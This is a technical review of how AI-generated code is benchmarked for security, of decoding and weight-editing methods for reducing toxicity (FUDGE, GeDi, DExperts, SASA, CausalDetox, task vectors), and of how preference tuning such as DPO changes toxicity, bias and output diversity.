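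Progress looks smaller in existing projects. On SusVibes, a set of 186 programming tasks in real Python projects, Kadam found that the frontier models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. A user who accepted any code that worked would introduce a vulnerability in about four tasks out of ten.

### Veracode's flat average

In contrast, Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% a year earlier. The company concludes that general progress in AI does not carry over to security, but it sells tools for finding security flaws and therefore benefits from alarming results.

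In each of the 80 tasks in Veracode's test, a model fills in the missing part of a single function, and the company's own static analyser checks the result for one of four weaknesses. Across all models tested since the series began, average pass rates were 87% for weak cryptography, 83% for SQL injection (commands hidden in database input), 15% for cross-site scripting (code hidden in web page content) and 12% for log injection (false entries in a program's log).

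This division helps explain why the average is flat. A model that passed every task in the first two categories and failed every task in the others would score 50%, and six of the eleven models in the July report scored between 50% and 53%. Once a model has learned the standard safe patterns for queries and encryption, it has little room to improve on that half of the test. The other half depends on whether a variable contains text from a user, which a single function often does not show. A model could still make the text safe as a precaution, but most do not.

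In July, Veracode called the failures on cross-site scripting and log injection "an architectural limitation" that more training data would not solve. Three months later, Veracode (2026) reported the first meaningful gain in the series, as the average rose from 56% to 62%. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) compares the two sets of results and finds that cryptography and SQL injection stayed flat, while cross-site scripting rose only from 15% to 18%. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from log injection, one of the two weaknesses that Veracode had attributed to architecture.

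The company's averages are also hard to compare over time, because each covers a different set of models, eleven in July and eighteen in October. The top score has barely moved. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place in October at 73%, about one task out of 80 more than the 72% Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5 Mini a year before. The announcement nonetheless presents 73% as a record that broke the previous high of 68%.

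### Why the benchmarks disagree

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% on Veracode's test and between 56% and 59% on BaxBench in the same month. The benchmarks differ in what the model must write, who judges the code and what counts as success.

| Benchmark | Task | Judge | Success means | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, October 2026 | Part of one function | Vendor's static analyser | No flaw found | 73% |
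| BaxBench | Server side of a web application | Functional tests and attacks | Working and secure | 59% |
| *Broken by Default* | A program for a risky task | Vendor's patterns and solver | No flaw found | 52% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Code that once had a serious flaw | Functional tests and attacks | Working and secure | 25% |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Veracode tests what a model does when both a secure and an insecure solution are available, so it leaves out weaknesses whose fix depends on the rest of the application. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* includes many such weaknesses. Neither test's scores can be used to estimate how much of the world's AI-written code is vulnerable, because neither uses a random sample of what programmers request.

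The tool used to check the code can shift its security score in either direction. Kadam cites a re-evaluation which found that static analysers had overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the programs they had passed as secure did not work. Blain and Noiseux report that CodeQL found none of 90 flaws for which their solver had produced an input that triggered the flaw. Static analysers also raise false alarms, particularly when they are run on only a fragment of a program.

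The definition of success can change which method looks better. When Patir and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and revise its own code, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 71% to 96%. But many revisions broke the program. The share of all programs that worked fell from 85% to 60%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 60.5% to 57.1%. In one case the model replaced an encryption method with a stronger one, and the software that had to decrypt the data could no longer read it.

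Studies can use the same category name for different flaws. Memory safety was the agents' best category in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* and one of the worst in *Broken by Default*. The benchmark attacks a known weak point in the finished program, while the solver in *Broken by Default* flags any size calculation that could overflow under its assumptions, so a program can withstand the attack and still contain a calculation that the solver flags.

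## Adding a safety check while text is generated

Ordinary decoding ignores the probability that the finished text will have a desired property. This probability is usually too hard to compute exactly. Fork-First Sampling avoids this problem for a protagonist's gender, because a single pronoun reveals it. Whether a text is harmless or a program is secure depends on more than one word, so researchers estimate the probability or replace it with something easier to compute.

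### Classifiers that predict how a text will end

FUDGE estimates the factor with a small classifier. To train it, Yang and Klein take finished texts, some with the property and some without, and cut each one off at every possible point. Each fragment keeps the label of its full text, so the classifier learns to predict whether the full text will have the property, even if the fragment doesn't show it yet.

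In one of the paper's examples, the text should be formal, and the candidates for the next word include "want" and "prefer". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "want" a probability of 0.4 and "prefer" 0.1, and the classifier estimates the probability of a formal text as 0.2 after "want" and 0.9 after "prefer". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.08 for "want" and 0.09 for "prefer", so "prefer" is now slightly more likely, although the model alone would write "want" four times as often.

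Yang and Klein tested the method on a task where early words constrain later ones. GPT-2 had to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line of ten syllables in the right metre. It succeeded in 0% of cases by itself, 21% after fine-tuning and 44% with FUDGE. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which let "clear" fall on the tenth syllable. The text became less fluent, as perplexity rose from 44 to 71. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

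The other tests covered topic and formality, not toxicity. The couplet classifiers had reliable labels to learn from because a simple program can check rhyme and metre, but nobody has such a program for toxicity.

GeDi, another method from the same period, gets its estimate from a language model trained on labelled text. This model gives each candidate token one probability for toxic text and another for non-toxic text. GeDi combines these using Bayes' rule to estimate whether the text would be non-toxic with that token added. Suppose the text so far is equally likely under both labels, and an insult has a probability of 0.020 in toxic text and 0.001 in non-toxic text. The chance that the text is non-toxic with the insult added is then 0.001/0.021, or about 5%. GeDi's model scores the whole vocabulary at once, whereas FUDGE's classifier has to evaluate each candidate separately.

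### Contrasting a clean model with a toxic one

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine three language models. The base model writes the text, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments pulls it one way, and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic comments pushes it away from toxicity. If their logits are z, z⁺ and z⁻, the next-token probabilities are

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

This multiplies each token's ordinary probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescales. Liu and colleagues set α to 2 for toxicity.

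The paper's example is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert, which is the toxic model, gives more weight to "her" than to "his". Suppose the base model gives "her" 0.3 and "his" 0.2, the expert gives them 0.2 and 0.3, and the anti-expert gives them 0.5 and 0.15. The combined weights are then 0.3 × (0.2/0.5)² = 0.048 for "her" and 0.2 × (0.3/0.15)² = 0.8 for "his". If these were the only candidates, the probability of "her" would fall from 60% to 6%. A word filter would miss this risk because no list of bad words contains "her". However, the method also makes harmless sentences such as "he grabbed her umbrella by mistake" much less likely.

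The toxic-copy method that Xu and colleagues tested in 2022 also steered away from ordinary words that fit the sentence. In DExperts, the expert corrects this weakness because it also gives those words a high probability, which roughly cancels the push away from them. When Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the base model, perplexity rose from 32 to 52 and toxicity also rose.

DExperts is also closely related to the missing factor. If both fine-tuned models were perfect, P⁺/P⁻ would, by Bayes' rule, be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds that the finished text is non-toxic. FUDGE uses the probability p instead. Because the odds grow without limit as p approaches 1, DExperts distinguishes sharply between candidates that are all fairly safe.

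The table shows results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Time is for one continuation of up to 20 tokens.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| Further training on the least toxic 2% of web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
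| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.334 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.186 |

PPLM was by far the slowest and had almost no effect. The small versions of the expert and anti-expert worked as well as the large ones and only doubled the running time. With an anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments, Liu and colleagues reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. They also used DExperts on a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens, and cut the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

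Human raters noticed less of a difference. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and judged the two equally fluent. This is consistent with the table. If every prompt carried the same risk, the two toxicity probabilities would correspond to about 2.9% and 0.5% of single continuations, so most of the pairs the raters saw would have contained no toxic text.

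DExperts truncates the base model's distribution before it applies the experts. This keeps out strange tokens, but it also limits the choice to tokens that are already likely under the base model. After a toxic prompt, many of these may be toxic.

### Using the model's own representations

Extra models take memory and time, so some methods get the second factor from the same model that is generating the text. In self-debiasing, this model also serves as the anti-expert, running a second time with a description of the unwanted behaviour, such as "sexist" or "violent", in the prompt. The method then lowers the probability of words that the description makes more likely.

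Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, use internal activations instead. Their method, self-disciplined autoregressive sampling or SASA, starts by running the model on about two million labelled online comments. It records the activations at the end of each comment and finds the flat boundary that best separates toxic from non-toxic comments. While the model writes, SASA computes which side of the boundary each candidate token would put the text on, and how far from it. A softmax turns these distances into shares π that sum to 1, and the new probabilities are

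softmax(z + β · π)

If two candidates have shares of 2.2% and 1.8%, setting β to 500 raises the first candidate's logit by 2 relative to the second's. This multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by e², or about 7.4.

Ko and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, in the sense that it maximises

Σ p(v) · π(v) − KL(p, original probabilities) / β

at each step. The proof is short. The expression equals a constant minus KL(p, p*)/β, where p* is the distribution that SASA uses, so it is largest when p equals p*. But the result holds for any π, even one that rates insults as safe. It guarantees the best trade-off between the score and staying close to the original model for one token, and says nothing about whether the finished text is toxic. The boundary is also optimal only if toxic and non-toxic comments form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape in the activations.

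Ko and colleagues compare SASA with RAD, which uses a separate model to score candidates. The results below are for the base Llama-2-7B model. The hard prompts are those that reliably led earlier models to write toxic text.

| Method | Ordinary prompts: maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Hard prompts: maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | 5.14 | 0.870 | 5.28 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.217 | 5.65 | 0.684 | 5.92 |
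| RAD, β = 500 | 0.143 | 6.41 | 0.481 | 7.33 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.188 | 7.01 | 0.624 | 6.75 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.146 | 7.34 | 0.528 | 7.03 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.101 | 7.59 | 0.426 | 7.20 |

SASA reaches the lowest toxicity on both ordinary and hard prompts. But on ordinary prompts, RAD at its strongest setting is less toxic and more fluent than SASA at β = 100, so SASA is the better choice there only for someone who wants the lowest toxicity regardless of fluency. On hard prompts, SASA at β = 500 is less toxic and more fluent than RAD. SASA also beat self-debiasing in a test with GPT-2 Large on hard prompts, with a maximum toxicity of 0.267 against 0.380 at similar perplexity.

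The paper also describes SASA as among the most fluent of about ten methods on GPT-2 Large, with a perplexity of 12.1 against 32.4 for DExperts. That comparison is invalid because the DExperts figure comes from earlier work, in which the unmodified GPT-2 Large scored 25.5, compared with 6.6 in Ko and colleagues' own measurements. Relative to these baselines, SASA raised perplexity by 83% and DExperts by 27%.

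SASA adds little time to text generation. A test run with Llama-2 took 3.1 hours with SASA, compared with 2.9 hours without it and 5.6 hours with RAD. These figures don't include an optimisation that would have made RAD faster.

On hard prompts, SASA lowered the toxicity probability more for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.892 to 0.171) than for the base Llama-2 (from 0.974 to 0.447). Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning made the activations more informative about toxicity. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning.

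Adding a ban on 403 words to SASA cut the maximum toxicity of Llama-2's output from 0.426 to 0.178. But perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7, probably because the ban blocks a word only when the model is about to generate it.

### Changing the activations

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, leave the decoding rule alone and change what it receives. They look for the attention heads most responsible for toxic text and add a fixed vector to each head's output z while the model writes:

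z ← z + α · σ · v

Here v is the average difference between the head's outputs for harmless and toxic versions of the same sentences, σ is the usual spread of its outputs, and α sets the strength of the shift. The shift changes all the logits together without scoring candidates one by one, and it applies whether or not the text is at risk of becoming toxic.

CausalDetox chooses heads in a new way. Inference-time intervention, an earlier approach, picks the heads from which a classifier can best detect toxicity. But a head can carry information without affecting the output, as the work on security-related heads showed. CausalDetox therefore estimates how far each head is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. The estimate assumes a linear relationship and uses a second neural network to account for influences that the heads share, such as the topic. The paper does not claim to identify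 the model's true causal structure.

On prompts based on ToxiGen, CausalDetox reduced the average toxicity of Llama-3-8B's output from 0.250 to 0.183, while the older way of choosing heads reduced it to 0.208. Perplexity stayed at 13.0 with CausalDetox but rose to 19.4 with the older method. Across four models and three datasets, CausalDetox always produced less toxic text than the older method, but the difference was often smaller than the variation between runs. The advertised sevenfold speedup applies to choosing the heads, which developers do once, not to generating text.

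When Llama-3-8B was tested on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with human rewrites, applying the safety check more strongly soon made the writing much less fluent. GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a three-point scale.

| Heads changed | Strength α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
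| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

The text in the last row is almost free of toxicity because it is barely coherent. Two human raters, who did not know which method had produced each text, gave the moderate setting an average toxicity score of 0.184, compared with 0.240 for the original model. With 60 texts per method, this is a difference of three or four texts.

One variant builds a separate vector for each input from the 256 most similar examples. It lowered toxicity on ToxiGen a little further, to 0.173, but perplexity rose to 14.8. Searching for the examples also slows generation.

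### When the classifier is biased

All these methods depend on somebody's labels for toxicity. If a classifier learns a small bias from those labels, decoding rules can greatly magnify it.

Suppose two continuations are equally harmless and equally likely, but a classifier gives the first a 99% chance of being non-toxic and the second, in a minority dialect, 90%. FUDGE would make the first 1.1 times as likely as the second. GeDi raises the classifier's estimate to a power, 30 in the recommended settings, which increases the factor to 17. DExperts squares the odds of being non-toxic when α is 2, so if its helper models had learned the same bias, the factor would be 121 and the second continuation would almost never be chosen.

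DExperts and SASA also define "toxic" differently, though both use the same collection of comments from Jigsaw. For DExperts, Liu and colleagues count a comment as toxic if at least half the annotators marked it so, which gives about 160,000 toxic comments. For SASA, Ko and colleagues count every comment with a toxicity score above zero, which gives about 598,000. So nearly three quarters of the comments that SASA learns to avoid are ones that most annotators did not mark as toxic.

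The evaluation mostly uses Perspective, another Jigsaw product, so it can't reveal a prejudice that Perspective shares with these comments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity classifiers can work against inclusion, and used human raters as a partial check. The raters judged which of two texts was less toxic, more fluent and more relevant, so they might not notice if a dialect became rarer across thousands of texts.

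Wang and colleagues warn that training on curated toxicity data may suppress harmless language, particularly from minorities, and that their own method could do the same. They cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, a 2021 paper by a different Xu and colleagues that is the usual reference for this concern. The training-data filters that Welbl and colleagues tested had a similar effect.

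There is some evidence that these checks help one disadvantaged group, women. Ko and colleagues had Llama-2 continue sentences about American actors and actresses. At least one of 25 continuations was toxic for 6.6% of the prompts about women and 3.1% of those about men, and both SASA and RAD removed the gap. Women therefore received less abuse, but the results don't show whether harmless text about them stayed as natural or as varied as before. A biased classifier would make that text less natural or less varied.

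### Requiring safe patterns in code

For code, developers can sometimes write down what a secure solution should contain. Fu and colleagues wrote such constraints by hand for CodeGuard+, a set of 91 programming prompts that cover 34 CWEs and come with tests of whether the code works. The constraints are phrases that the program must include or avoid. For 42 prompts, the constraint is to use a safe library function, such as `snprintf`, which, unlike `sprintf`, limits how much text it writes to memory. For a few others, it is a template for checking that an array index is within bounds.

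To enforce the constraints, the software keeps several partial programs at once. At each step it extends them with sampled tokens, skipping any that might lead to a banned phrase. It also makes versions that start or continue a required phrase. It then chooses which programs to keep, reserving places for those at different stages of completing the required phrases. Otherwise it would often drop a program that had just begun a bounds check, because the model gave the check a low probability.

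The table gives the share of programs that both worked and passed two security analysers, CodeQL and Sonar. Beam sampling is the same procedure without constraints. SVEN is CodeGen with additional security training.

| Model | Top-p | Beam sampling | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 26.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
| SVEN | 29.1% | 36.3% | 46.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.9% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
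| CodeLlama-34B | 44.5% | 49.0% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4 | 47.5% | – | – |

The fairest measure of what constraints add is the difference between the last two columns, about 10 to 17 points. The paper instead emphasises that CodeGen with constraints (51.25%) beat SVEN without them (36.3%), and that small open models with constraints beat GPT-4. Those comparisons were uneven because the constraints came from a person who knew which flaw each prompt was likely to produce, and SVEN and GPT-4 had no such help. The software could also generate up to 100 programs per prompt to obtain ten that met the constraints.

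The constraints mostly improved security rather than correctness. About 55% of CodeGen's working programs were secure with beam sampling, compared with 84% with constraints. These percentages are the share of programs that both worked and were secure, divided by the share that worked. CodeLlama's working programs also became more secure, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 82% to 70%.

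The remaining 16% of CodeGen's working programs had flaws even though they contained the required phrases. Including a phrase doesn't guarantee that a program is secure. The program can still call `snprintf` with the wrong size, or check that a pointer is valid after using it. Fu and colleagues found such late checks with MuCoLa, which adjusts all the tokens of a program together until the required phrases appear. A required word can go almost anywhere in ordinary prose, but a check protects a program only if it is in the right place. MuCoLa also confused similar punctuation, such as "[" and "(". With StarCoder2, 46% of the programs generated using MuCoLa worked, compared with 71% for constrained beam sampling.

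### Why SVEN's security rate fell

SVEN, developed by He and Vechev, steers CodeGen towards secure code with a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the prompt. Its security rate on CodeGuard+ is 71.9% by their measure, but 29.1% when the code must also work.

The original measure removes duplicate programs and those that do not compile, then reports the share of the rest that an analyser classifies as secure. It therefore counts code as secure even if it does nothing useful. For one prompt, SVEN generated only comments. For another, about deleting an email address from a database, it generated the incomplete query "SELECT?". With top-p sampling, only 43% of SVEN's programs worked, so its joint score could not have been higher than that.

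Removing duplicates distorts the measure further. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, its measured security rate is 50%, although a user would get secure code one time in ten.

CodeGen's score also halves, from 53.7% to 26.1%, when programs must be correct as well as secure. More importantly, the gap between the two models shrinks from 18 points to 3. About 68% of SVEN's working programs were secure, compared with 52% of CodeGen's, but fewer of SVEN's programs worked. SVEN's training data covered nine CWEs. With beam sampling, its joint score was 51% on prompts about those nine and 28% on the rest.

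### Security gained by deleting code

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, repeated this kind of test on a larger scale. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder, the constraints from CodeGuard+, and PromSec to small code models, using 2,341 Python tasks from two collections. PromSec rewrites the prompt until an analyser finds no flaws. On most models, the methods lowered the share of programs that both worked and passed three security analysers.

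The table shows what went wrong with DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench tasks for which the original model had written working but vulnerable code.

| Method | Became secure but stopped working | Of these, simply removed the vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 47% | 75% |
| SafeCoder | 14% | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ constraints | 21% | 68% |
| PromSec | 43% | 92% |

In one case with constraints, the new program contained only import statements and an empty function. The methods also broke programs that were already working and secure. SafeCoder broke 28% of them and PromSec broke 70%.

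The constraints raised the joint score for CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered it for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder, a much weaker result than Fu and colleagues reported. These researchers chose constraints based on the type of flaw that analysers had found in the original model's code, whereas Fu and colleagues wrote theirs for each task. A general reminder about a type of flaw probably helps less than knowing which function the solution should call, though even that reminder relies on information a developer would not have in advance.

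Dai and colleagues also show how much the choice of analyser matters. CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the programs secure for every model, with or without a security method. In a sample checked by hand, it found 2 of 21 vulnerable programs, while Bandit found 3 and Bearer 9. Llama-3.3-70B, used as a judge, flagged all 21 vulnerable programs but also all 21 secure ones. A decoding method that used any of these as its second factor would make the same errors.

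The results on one of the two collections deserve less weight. A language model wrote the inputs for that collection's functional tests, and GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of the tasks. So few programs work that the joint score cannot fall much.

### Changing the weights instead

SafeCoder and a newer method change the model itself, so that ordinary decoding can produce safer code. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on secure programs with the usual loss and on vulnerable programs with a loss that lowers their probability. It also includes general programming tasks to preserve the model's skill.

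Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tune two copies of a model on 803 pairs of secure and vulnerable programs. One copy learns to prefer the secure version in each pair and the other learns to prefer the vulnerable one, with the training concentrated on the tokens where the versions differ. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two task vectors, τ_secure and τ_insecure. The final weights are

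W = W_original + τ_secure − 1.5 · τ_insecure

The idea resembles DExperts, which subtracts one model's logits from another's at every token, but this method does the subtraction once, in the weights, so generation takes no longer than before.

The table shows the share of programs that both worked and passed CodeQL, on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks involving types of flaw that appeared in the training data. CoSec uses a small security model to adjust the token probabilities during decoding.

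| Model | Original | CoSec | SVEN | SafeCoder | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 62.2% | 64.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 61.4% | 75.5% | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 60.9% | 62.4% | 68.0% | 70.6% |

Task vectors, which change the model's weights, had the best score on five of the six models tested, all but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. CoSec, which reweights tokens with a second model, changed the score by less than five points in either direction on every model and roughly doubled the time per token. On these tasks, reweighting tokens achieved much less than changing the weights.

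The size of the gains is uncertain. There were 17 tasks, so each one accounts for almost six percentage points. Wang and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.1, at which a model tends to write much the same program each time, so 100 samples per task add little information. CodeQL was the only security check, and it missed most of the flaws in the sample that Dai and colleagues examined by hand.

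Another 12 tasks covered four types of flaw that were absent from the 803 pairs. Task vectors raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's joint score on these tasks from 36.7% to 75.8%, but raised StarCoder2-7B's score only from 46.7% to 48.7%. SafeCoder reached 78.3% on StarCoder2-7B, although its larger training set had included examples of three of the four types.

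## What later training removes and what it compounds

Fine-tuning a code model improved the security of its code more than reweighting its tokens during decoding did. Developers of general assistants rely on later training to make their models less toxic and less biased. This training changes the model's token probabilities but not the decoding rule applied to them. Later training can also add bias, particularly when the new training text comes from a language model.

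### How preference tuning changes the probabilities

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular form of preference tuning, trains on each pair of accepted and rejected responses with the loss

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, y⁺ and y⁻ are the accepted and rejected responses, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model doubles the probability of the accepted response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss also falls if both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability they lose then goes to responses that no rater compared.

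Suppose that the raters' choices reflect a reward r(y) for each response. The best trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the original model is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

SASA's decoding rule has the same form but scores one token at a time, whereas preference tuning scores whole responses and stores the result in the weights. If toxic responses have a reward 0.3 lower than harmless ones and β is 0.1, tuning divides the odds of a toxic response by e³, or about 20. The table shows the effect on three prompts, with temperature applied to a single choice between a toxic and a harmless response.

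| Chance of a toxic response before tuning | After tuning, T = 1 | After tuning, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 49% | 47% |
| 99% | 83% | 96% |

Tuning nearly eliminates toxic responses that were already less likely than not, but where abuse was almost certain, it remains the more likely response, and a low temperature makes it even more likely. Similarly, in a 2026 test of Llama 3.1 8B by Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, tuning reduced toxicity by a much larger factor after non-toxic prompts than after toxic ones. This result may not hold for the largest assistants, since the test used a small open model.

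### Toxic components that remain in the model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. They used 24,576 pairs of continuations. GPT-2 wrote the accepted continuation in each pair normally and the rejected one while PPLM steered it toward toxic text. On 1,199 prompts chosen because they lead to extremely toxic text, the average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

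Some of the vectors that GPT-2's layers add to its activations make insults and expletives more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) left these vectors almost unchanged, and every parameter in the network kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before DPO. Many tiny parameter changes together moved the activations away from the regions that switch these vectors on. Lee and colleagues made the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors, and they conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

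One of their prompts was "You are such a piece of". The original model's most likely next word was an expletive. After DPO, the most likely word was "work", but the expletive still ranked third. Greedy decoding would therefore always produce "work", while plain sampling would sometimes produce the expletive.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the toxic vectors explain only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. In each of four models, they took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity and set their activations to their post-DPO averages, without changing the rest of the network. If these neurons were the main cause of the reduction, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it did under DPO. The scores below come from the classifier Detoxify, with greedy decoding on the same set of prompts.

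| Model | Original | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in Gemma. DPO slightly changes the activations of neurons throughout the network. About half of these neurons push the output towards toxicity and half push it away, and the second half has the larger combined effect. When Yang and colleagues changed only the neurons that push it away, toxicity fell below the DPO level in GPT-2 and Mistral, as expected, because this test leaves out the neurons that work against the reduction.

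Their result changes the explanation of how DPO works, but it supports the view that DPO leaves most of the original network in place. In all four models, the neurons' output vectors after tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those before tuning.

### Less explicit bias, more implicit bias

Tuning can teach a model to reject a stereotype when asked about it directly without removing the underlying association. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on associations with negative traits, guilt and weapons. Explicit prompts asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", while implicit prompts asked it to match the words itself.

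Biased answers to the explicit prompts fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the tuned model. But on the implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative item rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random matching would give 50%.

Sun and colleagues argue that the tuned model reads "black" and "white" as colours, so the training that makes it careful about race has no effect. Stating that the words were colours hardly changed the share of biased answers (93.6%), while using names associated with Black and White people, such as DeShawn and Jake, lowered it to 38.5%. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, replacing the activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the share from 97.3% to 71.2%.

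The model may have taken "black" as a colour, in which case its answers may reflect black's use as a symbol of evil, or the fact that many revolvers are black. When the test used names, the tuned model leaned slightly the other way. The experiment clearly shows that direct questions can miss strong associations, but it is weaker evidence that tuning increased prejudice against Black people.

Testing with dialect avoids this ambiguity, because African American English can't be read as a colour. In experiments by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), models judged speakers of this dialect more harshly. Sun and colleagues cite these experiments as part of the evidence that bias persists in tuned models when researchers measure it indirectly.

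Logic puzzles can also test for bias indirectly. Jahara, Dredze and Levy, in *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, generate stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and neutral versions of puzzles that software can check. They report that safety measures suppress openly biased output, but subtler bias still appears during complex reasoning.

Letting a model reason before it answers may reduce its bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a word association test in which a model assigns each word in two lists to one of two groups. The score is the share of the first list assigned according to the stereotype, plus the same share for the second list, minus 1. A model that follows the stereotype for 80% of one list and 70% of the other scores 0.5, and random answers score 0 on average. Reasoning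 lowered the scores of some models but not all.

### Stories with more women than men

Later training may also reverse a disparity. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined stories by ten assistants about people in 106 occupations. Typically, 65% to over 80% of the characters were women. At least 80% of the stories had female characters in 35 occupations, and male characters in only five. Averaged over the occupations, every assistant wrote about a lower share of men than either US labour statistics or people's stereotypes would suggest.

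A model can produce an excess of women and still stereotype occupations. In the slope measure, the excess is a shift in the constant α, which can change while the slope stays the same. Suppose tuning multiplies the odds of a female character by four in every occupation. An occupation with 20% women moves to 50%, one with 50% to 80%, and one with 90% to 97%. Women become more common in every occupation, but the order of occupations from most male to most female stays the same.

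Counting characters also leaves out how the stories portray them. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3's stories described feminine characters mainly by appearance and linked masculine ones to power. It also cites a study of ChatGPT in which women were over-represented in stereotypically female fields and in some stereotypically male ones.

The size of the excess is uncertain. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of only about 2% between women and men, although women were again the larger group. With the paper's method for reducing bias, GPT-4 Turbo wrote more stories about women in 68% of occupations and more about men in none. But each occupation had only 24 stories, and it counted toward the 68% whether 13 or all 24 were about women.

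The cause is also unclear. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* suggests either deliberate efforts to reduce bias or behaviour that emerged unintentionally. Comparing each assistant with its base model would show whether post-training is responsible.

### Raters prefer familiar text

Preference data can also make output more uniform. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raters tend to favour responses that are more probable under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings does not remove this bias, because even a perfect estimate of the raters' preferences would include it.

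The formula for the tuned model shows what follows. Suppose the raters' reward includes an extra term α · log π₀(y), so that they like a response more if the original model finds it more probable. The tuned probabilities become

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(y) / β)

Equally good responses have the same r, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to the power 1 + α/β is equivalent to using a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, tuning has the same effect on these responses as T = 0.5, except that it applies to whole responses rather than to each token.

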